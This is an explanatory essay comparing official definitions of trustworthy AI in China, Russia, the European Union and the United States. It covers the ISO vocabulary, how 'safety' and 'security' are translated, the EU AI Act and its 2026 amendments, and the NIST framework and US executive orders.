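# How China, Russia, the European Union and the United States Define Trustworthy AI

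## What is trustworthy AI, and why compare four governments' versions of it?

Governments, standards bodies and researchers use "trustworthy AI" to mean artificial intelligence that people have good reason to rely on. An expert group advising the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019, a United States executive order put the phrase in its title in December 2020, and a Chinese white paper on trustworthy AI followed in 2021. *Competition of regulatory paradigms in the field of AI* (Ramich, Potemkina and Demina, 2026) compares these and other official texts. Russian officials speak of "trusted" AI, a similar but not identical idea, as explained below.

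Governments can easily endorse "trustworthy AI" because nobody argues for the opposite, but disagreements start when someone has to specify what a system must do to count as trustworthy.

### Trust and trustworthiness

A used-car buyer may trust a car with worn brakes because the seller is pleasant, and distrust a sound one because of a dent in the door. Trust is the buyer's attitude, and it has no effect on the condition of the brakes. Many countries require periodic inspections for this reason. An inspection doesn't repair the brakes, but it gives the buyer evidence of their condition.

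Standards writers also distinguish trust from trustworthiness. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, defines trust as the degree to which someone "has confidence that a product or system will behave as intended", and trustworthiness as an ability of the product or system itself. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' glossary, *Terms and definitions*, connects the two through "justified" trust, which rests on reliable evidence and is neither too high nor too low. A government could increase trust through advertising alone, but to achieve justified trust it has to decide what the evidence is and who collects it.

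### The international definition and its gaps

The most widely shared definition of trustworthiness is the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way", from ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 vocabulary standard for AI. A group in ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee for information technology, derived it by collecting existing accounts of trustworthiness and identifying what they had in common. Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a compilation for one of the committee's working groups, reproduces the definition with its notes. European standards bodies adopted the vocabulary unchanged in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), and a Russian edition, GOST R's *Искусственный интеллект. Концепции и терминология искусственного интеллекта* (2024), has been in force since 1 January 2025. Europe and Russia can share this definition and still have very different rules,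 because it leaves most decisions to whoever applies it.

ISO/IEC define a stakeholder as any person, group or organisation that can affect a decision, is affected by it, or believes it is. A chatbot's stakeholders therefore include the user, the company that runs it, the people whose writing was used to train it, and a ministry worried about what it might tell the public. The user may expect a frank answer about a politician, while the ministry expects the chatbot not to give one. Both are stakeholder expectations, and the definition of trustworthiness has no rule for ranking them.

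The definition also leaves the expectations open. The notes in Jeon list twelve characteristics as examples, including reliability, security, privacy, safety and transparency, but which ones apply depends on the context, sector and product. Fairness is not among the twelve, although the standard discusses it elsewhere. This flexibility makes sense because the same vocabulary has to cover both medical devices and film recommendations. But it also lets a government add or drop characteristics while keeping the same definition.

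"Verifiable" is a narrower claim than it sounds. The standard defines verification as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a product fulfils specified requirements, and a note adds that it gives assurance only of conformity to the specification. A content filter required to block every phrase on an official list passes verification if it does so, even if the list was a bad idea. The definition also leaves open who does the checking, which might be the developer, a private laboratory or a state agency. (In arms control, "verification" means checking whether another party is keeping an agreement.) The 2020 report also puts the specification of levels of trustworthiness outside its scope, so it contains no threshold that a system could pass or fail.

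### Words that do not match

Translation hides some of these choices. English separates safety, the prevention of harm in general, from security, which usually implies an adversary. Few languages make this distinction, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both, as in its terms for food safety and national security. Russian also uses one word, *bezopasnost* (безопасность), which appears in the term for fire safety and in the name of the Federal Security Service.

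This is a practical nuisance for engineers. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), gives the example of a car's perception system. The system may be dangerous because it performs poorly, even if no hardware is faulty, which is a safety risk. An attacker may also tamper with it remotely or poison its data, which is a security risk. Chinese documents can record both as *anquan* risk, so a reviewer who sees only that label may check the analysis of accidents and never ask for an analysis of attackers. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, wants Chinese engineers to use a separate word, *anbao* (安保), for security, but concedes that laws and standards have already fixed the old usage. Zhao does not suggest that Chinese researchers confuse the two ideas; they understand the difference but have no settled terms for it.

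The ambiguity is wider in politics. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, translates *anquan* as "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. For years senior Communist Party leaders called for AI that was *anquan*, reliable and controllable (*kekong*, 可控), and Sheehan judges from the context that they had national security and sovereign control in mind more than the technical soundness of the systems. From 2021 to 2022, the internet regulator made providers carry out *anquan* evaluations of their algorithms to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed citizens' economic or social rights. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for oversight of AI *anquan* in a passage that also covered food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, which suggests that it meant large-scale physical threats to the public. An English reader who saw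 "AI safety" in all three places could reasonably assume that they described one continuous policy.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) judges key parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety and security "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies, using the internet regulator's standards as an example. That judgment would mislead if taken alone, because the word "safety" also covers catastrophic risks. Sheehan documents growing concern among Chinese scientists and officials about the same catastrophic risks that worry their Western colleagues.

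Official Chinese texts use *kexin* (可信) for "trustworthy", which can also mean "credible". The related noun has a narrower meaning in engineering, where Zhao uses it for dependability, the group of properties that includes reliability, availability and integrity.

The Russian term, *doverenny* (доверенный), is a participle meaning that somebody has placed trust in the thing. In information security, it describes a product that has passed an official check. "Trustworthy", by contrast, describes a quality that a system has or lacks whether or not anyone has checked. A model can therefore be sound but not *doverenny* because nobody has submitted it for checking, or *doverenny* despite flaws that the check missed.

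Russian specialists have argued over this vocabulary. Garbuk (2020), in *The features of using the concept of "trust"*, warned that the word's history in the human sciences limits its use for machines, and that ignoring this could be dangerous where a "trustworthy" system handles critical tasks. *On assessing trust in Artificial Intelligence systems* instead treats the assessment of trust as a basis for auditing models, and draws on earlier work about *doverennye*, or trusted, AI platforms.

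"Security" is hard to translate between Russian and English for another reason. Several bodies spent more than a decade sponsoring a joint US–Russian glossary of cyber terms, but the efforts stalled on the word "cybersecurity". EastWest Institute's *Russia-U.S. Bilateral on Cybersecurity* explains that the Russians regarded it as inseparable from the broader subject of information security. Circuit Magazine's *The trouble with translating cyber* contrasts a British strategy for protecting the systems that underpin the internet with a Russian one that also gives the state authority over the information available on them. Giles and Hagestad (2013), in *Divided by a common language*, had already found that Chinese and Russian doctrine emphasised very different security problems from those that concerned the British and US governments, and that direct translation added to the confusion.

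An engineer, a government official and a buyer could all sign a joint statement containing the phrase "a secure and trustworthy AI system" and still judge the same chatbot by different standards. Suppose the chatbot gives an accurate answer on a forbidden political subject. Nobody has broken into it, no data has leaked, and it works as its developer intended. An engineer using the ISO definition of security, which concerns the protection of data and access to it, would have no security failure to report. An official running the *anquan* evaluations that Sheehan describes would find the kind of failure they are meant to catch. A Russian buyer might instead ask whether the product had passed its check.

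In English, too, the terms are confused. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) says that technical and policy communities use the two terms interchangeably or inconsistently, and notes that the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment of AI risks, extends "safety" to cover deliberate misuse. Even the EU and the United States, which say they share democratic values, saw the need for a joint glossary, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*.

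### What kind of document, and whom it binds

Governments define trustworthy AI in documents that vary widely in legal force, so human oversight may be binding in one document and an aspiration in another.

| Kind of document | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone within its scope | The EU's AI Act |
| Agency regulation | The firms and people the agency supervises | The Chinese internet regulator's rules on recommendation algorithms |
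| Executive order or directive | Mostly government bodies | The US order of December 2020 on trustworthy AI in federal agencies |
| Technical standard | Usually nobody, until a law, regulator or contract requires it | ISO/IEC 22989 |
| Voluntary framework | Nobody; organisations choose to follow it | The US AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 |
| White paper | Nobody; it sets out an analysis or a plan | The European Commission's white paper on AI of 2020 |

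The labels can mislead. The AI Act is formally a "regulation", which in EU law means a statute that applies directly in every member state, whereas a Chinese agency's regulation ranks below the national legislature's statutes. A voluntary standard can also gain force, becoming hard to ignore once a statute treats following it as evidence of compliance with the law.

A document with sweeping principles can have less legal force than one with more modest language, as two Chinese examples from Sheehan show. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry issued ethical norms that called for AI to remain "always under human control", but these were soft law from a single ministry. The internet regulator's rules on algorithms, from about the same time, used less sweeping language but placed obligations on companies.

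### What comparisons of official texts find

*Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024), a paper for the computing conference FAccT, is the largest study of shared vocabulary. The researchers read ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States and marked the passages on nineteen themes. Six terms appeared consistently: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The researchers found "broad agreement" and thought that governments could overcome the remaining differences.

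The definitions differ on fairness, however. Only Japan named categories that need protection, such as age, gender, nationality, race and religion. Canada did not discuss discrimination and relied on procedural fairness, a concept from its administrative law that entitles an applicant to an impartial decision-maker, a hearing and reasons. A benefits system that promptly explained every refusal but refused one nationality far more often than others might satisfy much of Canada's list and still fail Japan's. The fairness example supports a commentary on the same comparison from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which took the more pessimistic view that the definitions vary enough to affect interoperability and the sharing of technology.

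The study also searched 322,209 research papers from 2010 to 2021 for similar terms, but the terms often had different meanings there. The team read the fifty most-cited papers of 2021 for each term. Nearly two-thirds of those containing "bias" used it in a mathematical sense, as in the "weights and biases" of a model, rather than to mean unfair treatment. Accountability, a common term in the policy documents, appeared in 276 papers in 2021, compared with 14,812 for reliability.

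The five governments did not include China, Russia or the EU. The researchers started from close US allies because they wanted to inform American diplomacy, and they read only English texts. They shortlisted France and Germany but chose Britain, which invested more in AI and did more research on it. All five countries had already endorsed the same AI principles at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, so their agreement is weak evidence about how China or Russia defines trustworthy AI.

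Ramich and colleagues cover China, the EU and the United States, but not Russia. They counted keywords in official texts from 2017 to 2025. "Trustworthy" appears 127 times in the EU's 2019 guidelines and 21 times in the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. In the American documents, it falls from 23 mentions in 2023 to 6 in 2025. These counts are only suggestive, because the documents differ in length and the team chose different keywords for each government, with "innovation" the only one common to all three. They did not count "trustworthy" in the Chinese documents, even though one of these is the white paper on trustworthy AI. They also cite English versions of the Chinese texts, in which a translator has decided whether each *anquan* meant safety or security.

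The comparison that covers all four governments is *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, by two Moscow scholars. Pomozova and Litvak (2025) conclude that near-identical wording often masks different ideologies and goals. They are not neutral, since they hope Russia will win a following for its own ethical language. They also compare different kinds of text: guidelines for the EU, principles for China, a national strategy for Russia, and for the United States a set of principles, from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, that they say companies rely on. Still, their conclusion fits the evidence from the allied countries, where much milder differences in law and tradition were enough to give "fairness" different meanings.

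Lists of principles conceal differences because they leave out how an official should decide a case when two principles conflict. For example, a regulator might ask a company to publish its training data for the sake of transparency, and the company might answer that publication would weaken security by helping attackers. Somebody then has to decide which principle takes priority. Toney-Wails and colleagues observe that American and Canadian documents acknowledge this tension, and Canada exempts systems whose effects are brief and reversible from giving notice that they are in use. Another government could publish an identical list and resolve the conflict the other way.

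Money and influence depend on whose version prevails. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, an international security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that what counts as "responsible AI" will shape industrial advantage, markets and even the world order. That may overstate the stakes a little, but companies that sell in several countries already have to care about the definition, and so do diplomats who sign statements in two languages.

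### Four questions for each government

The used-car inspection suggests four questions for comparing the official versions without being misled by their wording. The first is what gets checked, since an inspection may cover the brakes but omit the tyres. The second is whom the check protects. Good brakes mainly protect the people in and around the car, while an emissions limit protects a whole city. The third is who certifies the result, which may be the manufacturer, a licensed garage or a ministry. The fourth is what happens after a failure, which may be a note in a file or the loss of the number plates.

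To understand how a government defines trustworthy AI, we can ask which properties it requires a system to have, whom those properties protect, who certifies that the system has them, and what happens to the system or its maker if it does not.

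## What does the European Union mean by trustworthy AI?

The European Union first set out its idea of trustworthy AI in 2019 as voluntary ethical advice. In 2024 it passed the AI Act, which made much of that advice binding for certain uses of AI, although many of those duties do not apply yet.

### The 2019 Guidelines

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* says that trustworthy AI should be lawful (it complies with applicable laws), ethical (it respects ethical principles and values) and robust (it works reliably, both technically and in its social setting). It treats all three as necessary but gives guidance only on the ethical and robust parts. The Commission had appointed 52 people from industry, universities and civil society to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which wrote the guidelines. The group received more than 500 comments on a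 December 2018 draft and published the final text in April 2019.

The ethical part rests on four principles, which the European Audiovisual Observatory (2019) summarises along with the rest of the document:

- **Respect for human autonomy:** AI should not coerce or manipulate people.
- **Prevention of harm:** AI should not cause harm or make it worse.
- **Fairness:** people should share the benefits and costs justly, and be able to contest decisions.
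- **Explicability:** people should be able to find out what a system does and why.

The experts admitted that these principles could conflict. Their example was predictive policing, which might reduce crime but only through surveillance that restricts people's liberty. They didn't rank the principles, but advised developers to reason through each conflict openly and not to go ahead with a system if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

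The principles are too abstract for an engineer to build to, so the group derived seven requirements from them:

1. **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions and supervise the system.
2. **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is accurate, resists attack and has a fallback if something goes wrong.
3. **Privacy and data governance:** personal data stays protected, and the data is of good quality.
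4. **Transparency:** people know that they are dealing with AI, and someone can trace and explain its decisions.
5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone.
6. **Societal and environmental well-being:** the system takes account of society, other living things and future generations.
7. **Accountability:** someone answers for the results, and people who suffer harm can seek redress.

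A list of questions helped developers assess their own systems, but nobody had to use it.

### How the AI Act took them up

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, its purpose includes promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act defines dozens of terms, including "provider" and "emotion recognition system", but not "trustworthy".

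The Act's link to the Guidelines is in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law. One recital in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), EU Monitor's copy of the Act as first published, lists all seven requirements and describes them as non-binding. Another says that the rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. The legal meaning of trustworthy AI in the EU therefore has to be found in what the Act requires companies to do.

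That depends on how they use AI. Commentators usually describe four tiers of risk:

- **Unacceptable:** the Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases.
- **High:** the Act allows these uses under strict conditions. They include AI in hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices.
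- **Limited:** the Act requires disclosure. For example, a chatbot's users must know that it is a machine.
- **Minimal:** the Act adds almost nothing for systems such as spam filters.

The same technology can fall into different tiers depending on where and why it is used. Software that infers emotions from people's faces is illegal in offices and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but in most other places it is high-risk.

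Sorting real products this way is harder than the list suggests. While the Act was still a draft, the appliedAI Institute for Europe tried to classify more than 100 AI systems. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) reports that the institute found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and couldn't decide about the remaining 40%. A company with a system in that last group doesn't know whether the main part of the law applies to it.

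### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys it. The Act calls the developer the provider and the employer the deployer. Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements that the software has to meet:

- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider works out how the software could harm applicants, reduces those risks, tests the result and repeats the process for as long as the product is in use.
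- **Article 10, data:** the training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider has to examine it for bias.
- **Article 11, documentation:** the provider writes down how the software works and how it meets the rules.
- **Article 12, records:** the software logs events automatically, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened.
- **Article 13, transparency:** the employer gets instructions that cover the software's accuracy and known limits.
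- **Article 14, human oversight:** a recruiter must be able to understand the ranking and overrule it.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the software must perform consistently and resist tampering.

Article 9 also requires providers to reduce to an acceptable level the risks that remain after they meet all the other requirements. None of the seven articles sets a numerical pass mark. The provider chooses metrics and thresholds that suit the product, tests against them, and in many cases declares the result itself.

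The Guidelines' seven requirements and the Act's seven articles don't match one to one:

| Requirement in the Guidelines | Binding counterpart for high-risk systems | What the Act leaves voluntary or to other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 | Supporting people's autonomy more generally |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | Very little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 | Most privacy rules, which are binding under data protection law |
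| Transparency | Articles 12 and 13 | Little, though Article 13 informs deployers and not the public |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10, on bias | Diverse development teams and public participation in design (voluntary) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Nearly all of it (voluntary) |
| Accountability | Articles 11 and 12, with further duties elsewhere in the Act | Compensation (other laws) |

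Article 1 of the AI Act lists environmental protection among the law's aims, but the rest of the Act does little to require it. Software that used ten times as much electricity as it needed to rank applicants could still satisfy Articles 9 to 15. Article 95 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) encourages companies to draw up voluntary codes of conduct covering energy efficiency and other parts of the Guidelines.

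A few provisions are firmer. Providers must report serious environmental harm from high-risk systems, and developers of general-purpose models must document energy consumption. The Commission must also ask European standards bodies for standards on energy and resource use. SDIA, a group that works on sustainable digital infrastructure, complains that the Commission rushed its request in May 2023, many months before the Act was final, and calls the list of companies' obligations "meager".

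### Whom the Act protects

The AI Act protects health, safety and the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. It gives government interests much less prominence. For example, an accurate chatbot answer that embarrasses a minister does not breach any requirement in Articles 9 to 15.

The Act also gives affected people ways to challenge the companies involved. An employer that relies on the ranking software must tell applicants that it does. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can demand that the employer explain the software's role in the decision and the main reasons for it. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach by a provider or deployer complain to the national authority, which can order corrections or take a product off the market. Fines for using a banned practice go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide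 annual turnover, whichever is higher, and for most other breaches up to €15 million or 3%.

The Act doesn't let an applicant demand an explanation from the provider, who may be the only party able to give a good one. It also gives no right to compensation, so an applicant who wants it has to sue under another law, such as product liability or data protection law.

### General-purpose models

The Act sorts AI by use, which doesn't work for a model that can write poems, code and medical advice. It therefore has separate rules for foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models. Under Article 53, their providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these requirements.

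Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Providers must test these models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risk covers threats to public security and to society as a whole, and providers answer mainly to the Commission's AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. The EU's conception of trustworthy AI therefore depends less on claims by individuals here than it does in hiring.

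The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose AI models, and its chapter on safety and security is for those whose models pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, but a recital to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no legal presumption of compliance.

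### What the Digital Omnibus changed

That 2026 regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Lawmakers gave two main reasons for postponing them. The technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise and assess companies. The Commission had proposed starting the rules only once the standards and other support were ready. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on fixed dates. The timetable is now as follows:

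| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure by chatbots, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
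| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

In December 2026, the hiring software doesn't yet have to comply with any of Articles 9 to 15. The right to an explanation is formally in force, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. An applicant who invoked the right today would probably not get an explanation.

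Some products may avoid the high-risk rules for much longer. If a developer starts selling its software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version after the deadline without meeting Articles 9 to 15. The exemption ends only if the design changes significantly, or in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Software companies update their products often, so how long the exemption lasts depends largely on which changes regulators count as significant.

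The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in places. The two new bans cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material and those that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The AI Office gained powers to inspect premises and impose daily penalties when an AI system and its underlying model come from the same company or group. Companies may now process sensitive personal data to detect bias in more kinds of system, under strict conditions.

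Other duties became lighter. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient understanding of AI, but they must still take measures to support it. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent rules for it into separate legislation by August 2028.

Parliament's debate in June 2026 showed little agreement about the simplification. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that several groups on the centre and right thought it too timid, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all. Articles 9 to 15, which describe what a trustworthy high-risk system looks like, are largely intact, but the EU has delayed requiring anyone to comply with them.

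### Was it ethics washing?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the expert group, attacked the Guidelines in the week they came out. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he used "ethics washing" to mean ethical debate that industry organises to prevent or delay real regulation.

Metzinger, a member of the group, helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. They included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and AI that people can no longer understand or control. Members from industry objected, and the final text referred only to "critical concerns". AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* draws on interviews with Metzinger and other members about how this happened. Three weeks before the Guidelines were published, Metzinger (2019) called them "strongly industry-dominated" in slides for the European Parliament.

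According to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger also thought the idea of trustworthy AI was "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. This is the weaker complaint, since engineers use the word for properties of a product, as the ISO definition does, and the Guidelines extend it to the people and organisations around a system. The Act also places duties on providers and deployers, who can deserve or betray trust.

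Regulation did follow, which is the obvious reply to the main charge. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators' initiatives consist of ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. Metzinger's own red lines are a fairer test, and the Act only partly meets them. It bans social scoring, but it doesn't cover autonomous weapons because military uses are outside its scope. It also doesn't ban AI that people cannot understand or control, though it requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

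Metzinger was probably right about how the group worked, but too pessimistic about what would come of it. Even in the op-ed, Metzinger called the Guidelines the best in the world on the subject, and in an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021) said the basic European idea was exactly right. The reason was partly commercial, since Europe had already lost to the United States and China in some areas of technology, and could compete by selling AI that people had ethical grounds to trust. However, Metzinger's charge was about delaying regulation as well as preventing it, and the first high-risk rules will apply more than eight years after the Guidelines appeared, if they are not postponed again.

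### Trustworthy or merely acceptable?

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the University of Oxford, make a different objection in their 2024 article *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*. They argue that the EU wrongly equates trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable. After reviewing research on trust in public institutions and in public-sector AI, they conclude that the EU has a simplistic view of trust and is overselling what its law can do. People's trust depends on much more than a product's risk level, including what they think of the institution using it, so they may distrust a system that meets every rule or trust one that shouldn't be in use.

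The wording of Article 9 supports them. It requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't define "acceptable" or specify who decides, which will initially be the provider. Suppose the hiring software wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants under fifty and 6% of those over fifty. The developer might sincerely consider that gap acceptable even though a 55-year-old applicant might disagree.

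Even the new ban on intimate images works partly this way. If a system wasn't designed to make such images, its provider breaks the ban only if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly make them and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, so the ban permits some risk.

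In the EU's defence, a law cannot require people to trust something, and a regulator needs a threshold that a company can pass or fail. Requiring zero risk would rule out nearly every useful system. The three researchers were also writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, which gave people no right to complain or to receive an explanation and did not require deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights. The final Act adds both rights and this requirement, so it no longer relies only on companies' judgments of risk.

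These additions partly answer the objection by giving people some evidence on which to base their trust and a way to challenge a system that doesn't deserve it. But the rejected applicant still has no say in where the developer sets the threshold, and usually learns of it only after the decision, if at all.

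## What does the United States mean by trustworthy AI?

The United States has no federal statute like the AI Act. Its fullest official account of trustworthy AI is a voluntary framework from 2023, and the federal policy around it has changed a great deal since. Several states have passed binding laws, which the White House is trying to override.

### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards. It doesn't regulate AI companies. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency spent 18 months on the framework with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the central chapter, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

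1. **Valid and reliable:** it does the job it is meant for, and goes on doing it.
2. **Safe:** under defined conditions, it doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment.
3. **Secure and resilient:** it keeps out intruders and copes with unexpected events.
4. **Accountable and transparent:** people who deal with it can get information about it, and someone answers for the results.
5. **Explainable and interpretable:** people can find out how it reached a decision and what the output means.
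6. **Privacy-enhanced:** it protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their information.
7. **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** its developers look for discrimination and other harmful bias, and deal with what they find.

Most of this overlaps with the EU's seven requirements, but human oversight and the well-being of society and the environment don't have their own headings. Human oversight comes up under safety, as the ability to step in or shut a system down.

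NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and shows it in a diagram as the base for the other characteristics. For example, if the hiring software from the previous section doesn't predict who will do the job well, an employer has no reason to rely on its ranking, even if the software stores CVs securely, explains every score and rejects men and women at the same rate. Validity isn't enough on its own, since accurate software might still leak the CVs it receives.

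NIST's base requirement is more demanding than the ISO definition of trustworthiness, which requires only verification. For NIST, validation requires evidence that the product works for a specific intended use, so software that correctly follows a bad specification can pass verification but fail validation.

The characteristics can also conflict. Suppose only thirty applicants over sixty have used the hiring software. Techniques that hide individuals' identities may make the results for such a small group too inaccurate to show whether the software treats older people fairly. NIST says that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but not how to resolve it. Organisations have to choose according to the values at stake and justify the choice openly. They also choose their own metrics and thresholds.

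NIST adds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is hard to reconcile with accepting trade-offs. If the weakest characteristic sets the limit, an employer that gives up some privacy for accuracy may end up with a less trustworthy system. The most sensible reading is probably that moderate trade-offs are acceptable, but strength in one area can't make up for a serious failure in another. NIST gives a highly secure but unfair system as an example of an undesirable one.

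### What an organisation does with it

The framework sorts the practical work into four functions:

- **Govern:** managers set policies and decide who is responsible for what. This continues throughout the other three.
- **Map:** the team works out what the system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** the team tests for those risks, starting with the most significant. NIST's *Measure*, from the guidance that accompanies the framework, also tells teams to document any risk or characteristic that they can't or won't measure.
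- **Manage:** the team decides which risks to reduce, whether to go ahead, and how to respond when something fails.

The NIST framework is voluntary, and OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists it as non-binding. An employer that didn't use it would face no penalty for that. Another employer could identify age bias as a risk in its hiring software, find that the software wrongly rejects older applicants more often than younger ones, record this and start using the software anyway. It would still have followed much of the framework, and no federal inspector would check the results.

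State law can give NIST's guidance some force, though. Texas, for example, lets a company accused of breaking the state's AI law cite substantial compliance with NIST's guidance on generative AI as part of a defence. When NIST edits that guidance, it may therefore change what a company has to show in a Texas court.

### Five executive orders

Presidents have set most federal AI policy by executive order. These orders direct federal agencies, and the next president can revoke them. The orders reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* include a standard clause under which they create no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

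| Order | President and date | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 13960 | Trump, December 2020 | Principles for agencies' own use of AI |
| 14110 | Biden, October 2023 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI in government and industry |
| 14179 | Trump, January 2025 | American dominance in AI |
| 14365 | Trump, December 2025 | Challenging state AI laws |
| 14409 | Trump, June 2026 | Cybersecurity and early government access to advanced models |

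Executive Order 13960 required civilian agencies' AI to be, among other things, accurate, safe, secure, understandable and traceable, and required the agencies to publish lists of where they used it. Biden's Executive Order 14110 went much further, covering civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy, and requiring developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results.

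Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, but left Order 13960 in place. Three days later, he signed Order 14179, which directed officials to find and undo measures taken under Biden's order that hindered American dominance. It also called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The word "trustworthy" appears in Order 14179 only in the title of Biden's order.

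### The Action Plan and the missing revision

In July 2025, the White House released America's AI Action Plan. *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (White House, 2025) describes the plan as containing nearly a hundred federal actions. Most of these concern faster innovation, data centres and exports, but the plan also calls for research into making AI more interpretable and robust, and for government tests of whether advanced models threaten national security.

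NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now opens with a note explaining that the plan told the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

NIST does not appear to have published the revision yet. In August 2026, more than a year after the plan, its website still had the 2023 text, with a notice that an update was in progress. That text includes fairness as one of the seven characteristics, and the chapter connects it with "equality and equity".

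The deletions might change less than the dispute suggests. The chapter on trustworthiness doesn't mention misinformation or climate change. The clearest target is the govern function's recommendation that organisations prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in their workforce. NIST could delete that passage and keep all seven characteristics. It could also rewrite the pages on fairness, which would matter much more.

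### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in late 2023 to test advanced models and write guidance on them. The institute's concerns included national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the center "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science" in its title.

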